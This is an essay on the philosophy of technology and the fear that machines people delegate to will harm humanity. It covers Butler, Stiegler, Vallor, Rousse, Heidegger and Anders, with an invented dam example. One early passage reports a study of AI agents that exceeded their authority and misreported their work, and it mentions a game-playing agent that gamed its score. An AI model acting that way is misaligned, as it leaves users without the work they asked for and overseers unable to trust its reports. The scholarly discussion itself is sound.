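# The fear that machines we delegate to will turn against humanity: philosophical arguments and evidence

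## What is delegated to machines, and the two ways it can endanger people

The fear that machines will turn against humanity is an old theme in the philosophy of technology, which studies what tools and technical systems are and how they affect the people who live with them. In fiction the machines usually revolt, but philosophers have mostly feared that people will hand over tasks and decisions to machines and be harmed without any revolt. This can happen in two ways. A machine may malfunction, failing to do what its makers built it to do or what its users told it to do. Or it may do that job so effectively that the result harms the people it should have served. The first danger is familiar from events such as power cuts, but most of the philosophical work is about the second, which is harder to state.

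Both fears presuppose delegation, which means handing a task or decision to another agent or system that then acts without direction at each step. Someone who sets a thermostat and goes to bed delegates the small decision of when to light the boiler, whereas someone hammering a nail delegates nothing, because the hammer moves only when the hand does. Whether using a machine counts as delegation also depends on how closely a person directs it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) observes that even a powerful AI system functions more as a tool as long as a person directs it coherently and continuously. When nobody can, perhaps because events move too fast, the system has to make sound decisions by default.

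*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into pieces, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. It sorts delegated tasks by how much freedom the delegate has in choosing its steps, how closely anyone monitors it, how easily anyone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo the effects. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, can't be undone. A delegation that is narrow, monitored and reversible gives little cause for alarm, however capable the machine. The arguments about catastrophe mostly concern cases where those conditions no longer hold.

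Ordinary users already run into problems when they let an agent decide how to do a task. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure. They left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the job. The remaining complaints were about agents that exceeded their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without getting anywhere. They point out that an agent can pass its developer's tests and still fail the person who handed over the work. When they surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures rated most severe were also the ones users thought hardest to notice. These findings don't give a failure rate for agents in general, because people post about what annoys them, but they do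 establish that in everyday use an agent can complete a task without giving the user what they expected.

Human agency is people's practical ability to set aims, make choices that take effect, and revise them. A town that votes for a dam but can never afterwards lower the water has lost part of its agency, even though it got what it voted for. Writers on technology disagree about whose agency counts. The 2019 essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* contrasts an engineering idea of control, meaning a designer's ability to specify what the machine will do, with a social one, on which everyone the technology affects should have a say. Its example is a teenager with a hand-me-down laptop that she barely understands and cannot afford to secure. The laptop's camera and microphone are compromised and record her without her knowledge, so she has no control in the social sense,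 even though the designers may have had all the control they wanted.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that kills millions but leaves survivors able to rebuild does not qualify, though a comfortable condition that nobody can ever leave might.

### Four standards for a machine that works

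The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports that philosophers of artefacts widely hold that malfunction makes sense only as a mismatch between what a thing does and what somebody intended. But several people are involved in making a machine, and they intend different things. In the usual picture of engineering design, engineers translate a client's need into a list of functions, then translate those functions into exact physical parameters for the parts. Clients tend to focus on one or two features and cannot spell out the rest, so the list of functions already leaves out part of what they need.

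Computing has the same hierarchy with more levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes six, from the user's intention through specification, algorithm, program and machine code down to the physical running of the hardware. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the one below it. The entry's example is a phone app meant to stop nuisance calls. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it at a set interval, and block any number on it. If a call centre rings from a new number the day before an update, the call gets through even though the app meets its specification.

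We can assess the fear about machines against four standards: the specifications of the machine's parts, its instructions, its users' intentions, and people's interests. The last three come from Gabriel, who asks which of them an AI system ought to follow and finds problems with each. A system can follow instructions too literally. For example, an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Following intentions works better, but people's intentions can be misinformed, or harmful to themselves or others. The standard of interests, meaning what is in fact good for people, catches those errors. Gabriel still goes on to moral values, because stealing may be in someone's interest. For a fear about harm to people, we can stop at interests, but we have to specify whose interests count.

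A machine can therefore pass one test and fail the next, and philosophers disagree about which failures count as malfunctions. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish "dysfunction", where an artefact does not or cannot do its job, from "misfunction", where it may do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects. They argue that software cannot dysfunction, because a badly designed program still carries out its design, so the error is the designers'. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, De Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that this argument rests on questionable presuppositions, including one they call "complete control", and that it would give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have. The disagreement matters in practice because a person who says "the machine failed" will look for a different remedy from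 a person who says "we asked for the wrong thing".

Misfunction is similar to the "working too well" that people fear, but not quite the same. Misfunction involves a side effect, which engineers could in principle remove while keeping the main effect. In the cases that trouble philosophers most, the main effect itself causes the harm.

Suppose a town council installs an automatic gate on the dam above the town. A sensor measures the height of the reservoir, and a controller opens or closes the gate to keep the water at the level the council has ordered.

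In the first year the sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller keeps the gate shut, as it should when the water is low, and the reservoir climbs towards the top of the dam until somebody notices. This is plain malfunction. A part has departed from its specification, and the ordered level goes with it. (The control program, fed a false number, has made no mistake, which is the sort of case Floridi and colleagues have in mind when they excuse software.)

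The council replaces the sensor. Some years later, a storm sends 900 cubic metres of water a second into the reservoir. To hold the level exactly constant, the gate has to release water as fast as it comes in, so it lets out 900 cubic metres a second and the town floods. A human keeper would have let the reservoir rise a metre or two above the ordered level to hold back the worst of the water. Every part met its specification, and the gate carried out its instruction to the centimetre, but the council had also meant the gate to avoid flooding the town. The gate kept the level by releasing the water that flooded the town, so the flood was not a by-product.

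So the council rewrites the instruction, this time correctly allowing for storms. For sixty years the gate controls the river better than any keeper did. The fields have water, the cellars stay dry, and people build houses on what used to be flood plain. The keepers retire, nobody replaces them, and the hand winch rusts. Eventually no one in the town can run the dam without the controller, or tell by looking at the river that something is wrong.

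| Invented case | Parts | Instructions | Intentions | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sticks | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Ordered level held while the town floods | meets | meets | fails | fails |
| Sixty years of good service, nobody can run the dam | meets | meets | meets | open to dispute |

Most of the philosophical argument is about the bottom right-hand corner. If the townspeople's interests consist of dry houses and watered fields, the gate has served them and there is nothing to fear until it breaks. But Gabriel's list of what well-being commonly includes has education, autonomy and a sense of self-worth alongside health, shelter and security. On that list, the town has lost something even if the gate never breaks. Asking the townspeople whether they mind won't settle the question. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people adapt their wants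 to their circumstances, and a generation that has never run a dam is unlikely to miss it. But people also give up skills all the time without injury, as most city dwellers have with shoeing horses. Anyone who thinks the dam is different has to explain why, and the most likely explanation is that the town's survival depends on the dam.

### Samuel Butler: mastery through dependence

The dam's third stage resembles the situation that Samuel Butler described in the 1860s. Butler, a graduate from England, was farming sheep in New Zealand, where he had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Butler was the first to turn unease about machines into an argument, but *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, finds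 earlier hints of it in an 1844 novel by Benjamin Disraeli, who marvelled at "machines making machines", and in the botanist Asa Gray's 1860 comparison of boat-building with natural selection.

Butler argues that machines have developed far faster than any plant or animal, progressing from the lever to the engines of a great steamship. He compares this development to natural selection, because people copy the useful designs and the rest die out. People also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expects to serve machines as intellect has served humanity. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

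Butler expects the machines to treat people well rather than massacre them, for the same reason that a farmer looks after cattle. They will need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. Humanity will stand to the machine as the horse and the dog stand to humanity, and will probably be better off than in its "present wild state". The machines will gain mastery because each day more people spend their lives tending them and it becomes harder to stop. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, without exception. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he argues, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

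That last step needs a further premise, that people who lose the power to give up machines altogether also lose the power to revise particular choices about them. People cannot do without wheat either, but few would call themselves its slaves. The dependence is also mutual, as Butler himself says when he calls the interests of the two races inseparable. A society that could not scrap all its machines at once might still be able to redesign or forbid any one of them, and would then keep much of its agency.

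Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* is about a country that has banned machines, and he recalled in a later preface that the 1863 letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the machine chapters, people come to submit to machines for economic reasons. They put enormous labour into making machines that make better machines because every improvement is profitable, and the machines, in the novel's phrase, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". This happens through a long run of sensible purchases, without anyone deciding to submit or any machine needing to want anything. A second worry in the novel is that machines may equalise people's powers so much that selection for bodily strength weakens and the human body degenerates.

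How far Butler believed any of this is uncertain. Commentators disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticise him, and in another letter to The Press, in July 1865, he took nearly the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs and people are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the philosophy of technology treats *Erewhon* as the point where writing about technology, long mostly hopeful, became mostly critical. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts that by 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought learning machines had turned Butler's fiction into a real danger.

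### Extinction, loss of control, loss of moral capacities

Butler's letter describes a bad future in which nobody dies of it. Discussions of dangerous machines often run that future together with two others.

Extinction is the simplest of the three to define. George Eliot imagined it in 1879, in a chapter that *Babbage Meets Darwin* sets beside Butler's work. In her account, machines learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, people become redundant and then feeble, and the planet ends up full of intricate activity with no consciousness there to enjoy it. The crucial difference from Butler's letter is that Eliot's machines can supply themselves, so the need for human labor is no longer a reason to keep people.

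Permanent loss of control leaves people alive, perhaps in comfort, but unable to change the course of the systems they live under. Butler's domesticated humanity is one version. Recent writers on AI describe another, gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly and lastingly lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what one includes in humanity's prospects. Butler's future might be an improvement to somebody who cares only about how pleasant lives are, but it is a disaster, even if a comfortable one, to somebody who thinks that directing one's own life is a large part of what makes it worth having.

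The loss of moral capacities is a separate danger. These are the abilities that moral life needs, such as judgement, care, shame, a sense of justice and the readiness to take responsibility. At the invented dam, some fields have to be flooded in a bad year so that others stay dry. The old keeper chose which, and had to face the farmers in the market afterwards. Now the gate applies a formula. The council may still have formal control, since it owns the dam, holds the keys and has the legal right to change the formula at any meeting, but none of its members has ever had to make such a choice or answer for one. People could therefore lose these capacities without losing control, and they could also lose control with their capacities intact, as the subjects of a conquered country do.

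One loss may lead to another. A council with no practice in judging floods will be slow to see that the formula has gone wrong, and if the town cannot correct its dam, its people may one day drown. But each step is a separate claim. Evidence that people lose a skill when machines take over the practice does not by itself show that they cannot regain it, and the loss of moral capacities is an existential risk only if it is both drastic and permanent.

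## Technology as a source of moral capacities and a threat to them: Stiegler and Vallor

People who fear that machines will erode our moral capacities seem to assume that we had those capacities before we had machines. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler rejects that assumption in *Technics and Time, 1* (1998). He argues that humans have never existed without tools, and that shame, justice and politics grew out of life with tools. If he is right, nobody can protect moral life by keeping technology out of it, because technology has always been part of it.

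### What Prometheus could not steal

Stiegler draws mainly on a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1924. The sophist Protagoras, who earns his living by teaching people to be good citizens, tells the myth in reply to Socrates, who doubts that this can be taught. Socrates points out that the Athenians listen only to shipwrights when they debate shipbuilding, but to any smith or shoemaker when they debate government, so they apparently do not think that government is something an expert can teach.

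The gods have made the mortal creatures out of earth and fire, and ask two brothers, Prometheus ("forethought") and Epimetheus ("afterthought"), to equip them. Epimetheus persuades his brother to let him do it alone. He balances the species so that none will die out. Strong animals are slow and weak ones are fast, small ones get wings or burrows, and prey animals have many young. By the time he reaches humans, he has nothing left. Prometheus comes to inspect the work and finds them naked, unshod and unarmed on the day they are due to emerge from the earth. In desperation, he steals fire and practical skill from the gods Hephaestus and Athena. With these, humans set up altars, form words, make houses, clothes and beds, and get food from the soil.

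Humans still nearly die out, because they live scattered and wild beasts kill them. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again, because they lack the civic art, which Prometheus could not steal from the guarded citadel of Zeus. Fearing that the whole race will perish, Zeus sends Hermes with *aidōs* and *dikē*, which Lamb translates as respect and right, and others as shame and justice. Hermes asks whether to give them only to some people, like the other arts, where one doctor serves many patients, or to everybody. Zeus tells him to give them to everybody, since cities cannot form if only a few have a share, and orders that anyone who cannot take a share be put to death.

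His answer implies that a town can delegate medicine to a doctor but cannot delegate justice to a specialist, because the other citizens would go on wronging one another. Anyone who expects machines to take over moral decisions as they took over weaving has to explain why this limit no longer holds.

Another dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, has a story about a tool that damages the ability it was meant to help. The Egyptian god Theuth, inventor of numbers, astronomy and draughts, presents the art of writing to King Thamus as "an elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus replies that inventors are poor judges of their own inventions. He says that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory and become forgetful, and that they will read many things without a teacher and so seem wise while knowing little. Socrates adds that a written text, like a painting, cannot answer questions, though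 he accepts that a man may sensibly write reminders for his old age. The Greek word translated as "elixir" is *pharmakon*, which can mean a remedy or a poison. Stiegler later applied the word to all technology, which he saw as both.

### Stiegler's argument from tools

Stiegler turned for evidence about human origins to the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan, whose *Gesture and Speech* (1993) first came out in French in 1964 and 1965. As Lewis explains in *Of a mythical philosophical anthropology*, Leroi-Gourhan held that walking upright freed the hands from walking and fighting so they could use tools, and that the upright body and the tool therefore arrived together. This contradicts Rousseau, who imagined the first human as already upright, with free hands but no tools. Johnson (2022) describes this prehistory as the basis in natural history for Stiegler's thesis that humans and technology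 determine each other.

An animal inherits its genes and learns from its own life, but on Stiegler's account what it learns dies with it. A chipped flint outlasts its maker, and somebody born later can pick it up and work out how to use it. Stiegler calls this third kind of inheritance "epiphylogenesis", which Roberts, in *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, defines as the preservation of individual experience in technical objects. Writing greatly extends this kind of memory, and so do later devices. Leroi-Gourhan's chapter on expanding memory runs from oral transmission to punched cards and electronic storage.

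Stored memory gives people a past they did not live through, and making a tool means anticipating a use for it. Vignola (2024), in *Dall'Epimeteo dimenticato alla politica di Ermes*, shows how Stiegler derives from this the human sense of time, including the knowledge that one will die. For Stiegler, moral life arises from mortality, because mortals have no fixed nature to hold them together and must keep deciding together how to live. He treats shame and justice as the shared feeling of that condition. Their meaning is never settled, so people have to interpret it afresh in each situation. Politics, on this view, is a technique that everybody must have, unlike other techniques, just as writing in ancient Greece became, at least in principle, a skill for everybody.

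Archaeology supports the early steps fairly well. Statistical modelling in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the first deliberately flaked stones to about 3.9 million years ago, earlier than any tool yet found and more than a million years before the oldest known fossils of our genus. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* finds no sign that toolmakers lost the knowledge between 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* reports stone tools from three dates, spread over some 300,000 years, at a single place in Kenya. So our ancestors seem to have relied on tools, and kept making them, before anyone we would call human existed.

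The later steps of the argument are much weaker. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* suggests that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees probably used tools too, so tool use by itself cannot be what makes a creature moral. Brains and tools do seem to have developed together, but *Exploring the cognitive underpinnings of early hominin stone tool use* warns that the link is hard to establish from fossils. An animal's learning also does not always die with it, since young songbirds learn their songs directly from older birds, without any object to pass them on.

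The weakest step in Stiegler's argument is from making tools to anticipating death. Expecting an edge to cut a carcass is a kind of anticipation, but it is very different from expecting one's own death. Leroi-Gourhan separated the two, attributing technical intelligence to early toolmakers but reflective intelligence only to *Homo sapiens*. According to Vignola, Stiegler objected that any real anticipation involves a relation to death. This objection seems to rest more on how he defines anticipation than on evidence about toolmakers.

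The more modest claim that technology is sometimes a condition of justice still holds. Much of today's moral and political life depends on stored memory, including laws, contracts, debts, court records and the names of the dead. Without the objects that hold them, a large society could not keep its promises for long. This doesn't show that the sense of justice came from technology.

### Does the myth support him?

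Stiegler treats the story in the *Protagoras* as a single event told in stages. In his reading, humans lack qualities of their own, Prometheus compensates by "putting them outside themselves" in tools, and shame and justice follow from that condition. But in Plato's text, Prometheus supplies nearly everything we would call technology, and it fails to save anyone. Humans still need shame and justice, which come from Zeus, whose citadel Prometheus could not enter.

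Bonazzi (2022), in *Political, All Too Political*, argues that the purpose of Protagoras's myth was to show that technical skill was not enough. He calls it "a very subtle attack against technai" (the Greek word for arts and crafts). Other Greek accounts of progress, such as those of Aeschylus and the medical treatise *On Ancient Medicine*, credited technical skill with lifting people out of savagery. Protagoras was probably the first to insist on its limits. Skill helps against cold, hunger and disease, but the cities in his story fail because people wrong one another.

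Stiegler can be partly defended. In the story, humans lack the civic *art*, and in Lamb's translation Zeus speaks of shame and justice alongside "other arts", which suggests that he counts them as arts too. The order of the gifts may also matter less than it seems. Bonazzi himself reads the myth as an analysis of what human life requires and thinks reading it as history is a mistake. Lewis makes a related point about Stiegler's project, that anyone who tries to tell how humans and tools arose together ends up putting one first, because a story has to start somewhere.

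Stiegler's best support comes after the myth, when Protagoras argues that people learn virtue. He points out that everybody gets angry at a man for being unjust, though nobody scolds him for being ugly or puny, and this anger makes sense only if he could have learned to be just. The teaching starts with nurses and parents. At school, children memorize the written works of good poets so that they will envy and imitate the good men in them. Afterwards the city makes them live by its laws, as a writing-master draws lines for pupils to follow. Moral education in Athens therefore relied heavily on writing, which fits Stiegler's claim that politics presupposes "a praxis of the letter". But the first lessons, in which a nurse told a small child that this is just and that is unjust, required no tool.

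Bonazzi also notices that specialised crafts seem to require an existing community. A doctor needs patients who live nearby and do not rob him, so medicine depends on some justice already being there. The text therefore supports the view that crafts need some justice and a large city's justice needs some crafts, but not Stiegler's stronger claim that shame and justice arise from technology. The literal story is the more worrying of the two readings for the fear about machines, because technical power can grow without moral capacity if they come from different places.

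### If everything is remedy and poison

One objection to calling every technology a pharmakon is that the term applies equally to penicillin and nerve gas, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024) put a version of this objection to Stiegler in the interview *Bernard Stiegler*, suggesting that heroin and caffeine differ as substances, whatever people do with them. Stiegler disagreed, replying that no pharmakon is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb, because the harm depends on the situation and the dose. He even doubted that bebop would have been possible without heroin.

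He did, however, offer two criteria: expert knowledge of what the technology does, and *savoir*, the practical know-how that people get from experience, as in cooking or bringing up children. People with such knowledge "adopt" a technology, as a patient may take morphine briefly and at the right dose, while people without it merely "adapt" to the technology and may become addicts. Otherwise he recommended judging case by case, and said that no general framework would provide ready-made answers.

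These criteria do count against handing a task to a machine when nobody involved still understands the machine or the task, as in the town at the dam's third stage. But they make nearly everything depend on the user, and design matters too. A drug that weakens the will to stop makes skilled use harder for everyone, and so may a device whose makers profit from its overuse.

Another difficulty with know-how gained from experience is that it comes late. Stiegler stresses that people, like Epimetheus, understand only afterwards, learning from accumulated errors and becoming careful too late. Learning late is good enough with most tools, but not with a technology whose first serious error is final. An account of how people turn poisons into remedies works only if they survive the poison, and Stiegler himself writes that mortals, unlike other animals, can destroy themselves as a species.

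### Vallor: moral skill needs practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, also holds that technology can build moral capacities or wear them down, but she needs no theory of human origins to say so. She starts from a debate in the sociology of work. Twentieth-century automation devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans, and at the same time created demand for new skills in engineering and offices. Vallor asks whether something similar can happen to moral skills. Her argument comes down to these steps:

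1. Practical wisdom and a virtuous character require moral skills, such as noticing that somebody needs help and judging what kind.
2. People acquire and keep moral skills by practising them.
3. New technologies remove some occasions for practice and add others.
4. So new technologies can cause moral deskilling, and they can also cause moral upskilling.

The conclusion is about what can happen. Vallor turns it into a warning by adding that market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcome, and that the matter deserves attention and perhaps intervention.

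Vallor's three cases are automated weapons, new media and social robots. A soldier deciding whether the figure on a roof is a fighter or a child with a stick exercises restraint and discernment under pressure. If the weapon chooses its own targets, the soldier no longer makes that decision, and the army may eventually have no officers who have ever made one like it. Simulators could instead help soldiers develop these skills by letting them practise such decisions without putting lives at risk.

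Attention is the skill that new media most obviously affect. Noticing that a friend's voice has changed takes a few minutes of undivided listening, and a person who switches between three conversations on a screen gets little practice at it. Yet the same screen lets a son who lives abroad talk to his mother every evening.

A robot that lifts, feeds and entertains an old man spares his daughter a lot of work. It also takes away chances to learn patience, or to get used to the thought that she too will need care one day. But exhausted carers can learn resentment as easily as patience. A robot that did only the lifting might leave her with enough strength for the rest, so which tasks the family delegates matters more than whether it buys a robot.

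The carer's resentment points to a gap in the argument. Practice strengthens whatever people actually do, and a soldier who makes many decisions to kill may become callous instead of wise. To develop moral skill, people need the right kind of practice, with some way of finding out when they have judged badly. Some of the occasions that machines remove did not offer this. People may also make up in one part of life for practice they lose in another. How much skills fade when machines take over has to be measured, but Vallor's argument does not depend on any particular rate.

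It does improve on the pharmakon in one respect, because an observer knows what to look for. For any particular device, one can list the moral decisions people made before it arrived and check which they still make.

Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, applies the argument to AI using an analogy with airline pilots. Pilots leave the uneventful middle of a flight to the autopilot but handle take-off and landing themselves, because those are the skills they must not lose. Green thinks morality is similar. Most people refrain from stealing without thinking about it, and need their skill for hard cases, such as resisting pressure to do wrong. This suggests a sensible division of labour, but it assumes that easy cases teach nothing, whereas a child who learns to admit to breaking a cup may be preparing to admit to something worse.

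Green also places moral deskilling in a long history of specialisation, which he regards as partly good. He warns that if people hand complex decisions to AI in the same way, very few may be able to tell when it is making mistakes. Moral judgement would then be distributed as the Greeks distributed medicine, with one expert for many laymen, which Zeus told Hermes not to do.

### Rousse: care as a set of skills

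Vallor's argument leaves open which skills matter most. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, B. Scot Rousse (2026) proposes care, meaning the capacity to have things matter to one at all, rather than affection. He reinterprets enfeeblement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's term for the loss of human knowledge and ability as machines run more of civilisation. Rousse thinks the deeper loss would be people's involvement in the world and with each other. He divides care into four skills and describes how AI systems might erode or support each of them.

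| Skill | What it involves | How AI could erode it | How AI could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptivity | being struck by something before working out its use | it smooths away friction and preselects the options, as dating apps do | it leaves room for chance and for what does not fit the plan |
| Articulation | turning a vague sense that something is wrong into words others can share | it writes the message or the argument for the user | it helps users find their own provisional words |
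| Commitment under uncertainty | staking oneself on a person or project without guarantees | it always recommends the "best" option and minimises risk | it clarifies what is at stake and leaves the risk with the user |
| Coordination | making requests and promises, and repairing them when they break down | it handles the scheduling and negotiating for people | it strengthens people's own dealings with one another |

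According to Rousse, none of the four is ever finished. A parent, for example, does not complete the task of caring about a child. A system that treats each concern as a problem to solve therefore takes away the occasions people have to practise caring. This is a clear case of working too well, because the loss occurs even when the system gives the user the good answer they asked for.

Rousse writes that if AI drafts our communications and arguments, we lose the process that turns a half-formed concern into a real commitment. But people who could not write have long dictated letters to scribes, and we don't assume they loved their families less. The harm seems most likely when the machine also supplies the content, so that senders never have to work out what they think. Rousse offers a design framework and reports no experiments, so the size of any effect remains unknown.

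Rousse also holds that care, as he defines it, is morally neutral. A drug cartel cares about its business as much as Médecins Sans Frontières cares about its own. To be ethical, care must respect accountability, autonomy, reciprocity and non-domination. So an AI system could support all four skills in a gang of thieves, making them more committed and better coordinated. Losing the capacity to care would destroy a precondition of moral life, but keeping it would not ensure that people treat each other well. They would also need something like Stiegler's shame and justice, which care alone does not supply.

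### Has technology widened moral concern?

Vallor and Rousse focus mostly on how well people exercise their moral capacities. Technology has sometimes also extended the range of those capacities, meaning the set of people or animals whose suffering a person takes into account. Protagoras's schoolboys admired good men they had never met because poets had written about them. From 1788, British abolitionists circulated a printed plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing the captives lying in rows across its decks, so people who lived far from any slave port could see what the trade involved. A new phrase can have a similar effect once it spreads. Rousse gives the example of "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a pervasive wrong and organise against it.

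This doesn't show that printing makes people kinder. Newspapers of the same period advertised slaves for sale, and the *Brookes* was itself a product of technology. The plan moved people who were already receptive, at a time when a political movement was telling them what they could do. It is hard to determine how much of the credit belongs to the press and how much to the movement, and one famous picture is not enough evidence to decide.

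Technology might also lead people to care about more strangers while weakening their skill at caring for anyone, so evidence that it has widened concern does not refute Vallor. Someone who sees a famine, a war and an earthquake on one screen in ten minutes sees more of human suffering than a medieval villager did, but also gets practice in ignoring it. In his interview with Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, Stiegler accepted that distraction is often harmless, and objected only to producing it on a scale that breeds indifference and "moral insensibility".

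It also matters whether a technology gives people more to judge or does the judging for them. The plan of the *Brookes* gave people more to judge, and so would the AI that Green hopes for, which would draw their attention to ethical issues they might otherwise miss. The dam's formula for flooding fields does the judging for them. But delegation doesn't always narrow concern. Taxpayers who fund a public hospital delegate the care of strangers to nurses, and far more strangers get care than if everyone relied on their neighbours' kindness. The taxpayers may be no better at caring as a result, and perhaps a little worse. Someone who judges the arrangement by the taxpayers' character will see a loss that the number of patients treated doesn't show.

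## The danger of a technology that works: Heidegger and Anders

In September 1966, two journalists from the German magazine *Der Spiegel* asked the philosopher Martin Heidegger what people had to complain about when everything was functioning. New power stations were being built, factories were busy, and people in the industrial countries lived well. Heidegger answered that the functioning itself was uncanny. He said it drives people on to still more functioning, and technology tears them loose from the earth. He had recently seen photographs of the Earth taken from near the moon, and they had frightened him. He thought humanity was already being uprooted, without any need for an atom bomb.

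The magazine printed the interview in 1976, after his death, as he had wished. In it he also denies that modern technology is a tool. People use a tool for a purpose they already have, and they can put it down afterwards. Heidegger thought that modern technology affects how things look to people before they form any purpose.

### Enframing

Heidegger makes the argument behind this answer in *The Question Concerning Technology*, first given as a lecture in 1953. The essay begins with the usual definition of technology as a means to an end and a human activity. It is more careful here than the interview, and accepts the definition as correct even for jet aircraft and power stations. But a correct description can miss what matters most about a thing, as when somebody describes a wedding as a transfer of property.

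Heidegger then asks what it is to make something, using a silver chalice as his example. Following his own reading of the Greeks, he holds that the silver, the shape, the religious rite and the silversmith are jointly responsible for the chalice, although we would normally say that the smith causes it. Together they let something appear that was not there before, which Heidegger calls "revealing". The smith has to consider what silver can become and what the rite requires.

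Modern technology also lets things appear, but in a way that Heidegger calls "challenging". Its users demand that nature supply energy which they can extract and store. The miller at an old windmill has to wait for the wind, whereas land with coal under it now appears from the start as a mining district. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. The hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure, which drives turbines to generate electricity for a long-distance network. Heidegger contrasts this river with the one in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine". He considers the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, and replies that it is one only as an object for tour groups sent there by the "vacation industry".

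He calls whatever appears in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for further orders. Heidegger thinks this outlook includes people too, and points to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. In another of his examples, a forester walks the same woodland path as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now directs his work. It sells cellulose to paper mills, whose paper goes to newspapers that supply the public with ready-made opinions.

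Heidegger calls this whole outlook, in which everything appears as a stock to be ordered and used, enframing (*Gestell*). No machine is an example of it. People do the ordering, but they did not choose to see the world as something to order, any more than medieval Christians chose to see it as God's creation.

Heidegger sees two dangers in this. People who treat everything as stock come to count as stock themselves, even while they think of themselves as lords of the earth. Enframing also drives out every other way things can appear, until people no longer notice that there are others. He writes that "the actual threat has already affected man in his essence", so lethal machines are not the main threat.

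In the invented example of the dam, the town seemed to lose something only once nobody could run the gate by hand. Heidegger would place the loss much earlier, when the town came to see the river as a water level to maintain, and he would say that no improvement to the gate could undo it.

### The will to master technology

Heidegger thinks that the natural response to a dangerous technology, trying to get it under control, is part of the problem. People who regard technology as a means conclude that everything depends on handling it properly, and they want to master it even more as it seems to slip away. But he considers regulating and securing things to be the chief marks of enframing. Someone trying to master technology treats it, and the people who run it, as more stock to put in order. A town that fears its dam, installs a system to monitor it and keeps a reserve of trained operators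 on call has extended the outlook he describes. Some critics now say the same of research on AI risk.

Even if Heidegger is right and better control leaves enframing unchanged, it doesn't follow that better control makes matters worse. The second system may have saved its town from drowning.

Heidegger did not think the situation hopeless. He quotes two lines in which Hölderlin writes that where there is danger, "the saving power" also grows. He argues, roughly, that people can order things about only because things appear to them, and that this appearing is not their own work. Someone who recognises enframing as one way for things to appear sees that there can be others, and that people have a part in them which mere stock could not have. Seeing the danger clearly is therefore the beginning of the way out. He insists that enframing is "never a fate that compels", and he looks for help to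 art, which the Greeks called *techne*, the word they also used for craft. He adds that nobody can tell whether art can do this. In the *Spiegel* interview he was gloomier, and said that only a god could still save us.

### Anders: ashamed of being born

Günther Anders, who had studied under Heidegger and Edmund Husserl, adopted much of this but took it in another direction. He fled Nazi Germany in 1933, lived in exile in North America, and settled in Vienna after the war, as Schraube recounts in *Torturing Things*. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), in English *The Obsolescence of the Human*, Anders also denies that modern devices are means. A means is something a person looks for after choosing an end, but the devices people live among determine a great deal before anyone chooses.

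When Anders said this about radio and television at a conference, someone objected that people can always switch the set off or not buy one. Anders argued that those who switch off still have to live among people whose picture of the world comes from broadcasts, and that the events themselves have changed because organisers arrange them to broadcast well. He compared the listener's freedom to choose a programme to that of condemned prisoners who may choose whether the beans in their last meal are served sweet or sour.

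Anders's best-known idea is "Promethean shame", the shame people feel before products that are better made than they are. An essay from the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College explains it as shame at having been born instead of made. Unlike a product, the human body wasn't designed for the work it now has to do, and a person who dies can't be replaced with an identical copy. Anders imagines a man in front of a computing machine who feels "ill at ease in his creaturely skin", in a translation that Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) takes from the writer Nicholas Carr. Carr thinks the passage describes people's encounters with generative AI very well.

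Anders's main evidence for this shame is the modern passion for photographs. A photograph gives people a sort of spare copy of themselves, and he thinks we idolise film stars because they exist in thousands of copies, like a brand of nail varnish. He admits that it would be an exaggeration to say everyone wants to be a mass product. In his view, people want to stop being unique and mortal, without a clear idea of what they want instead.

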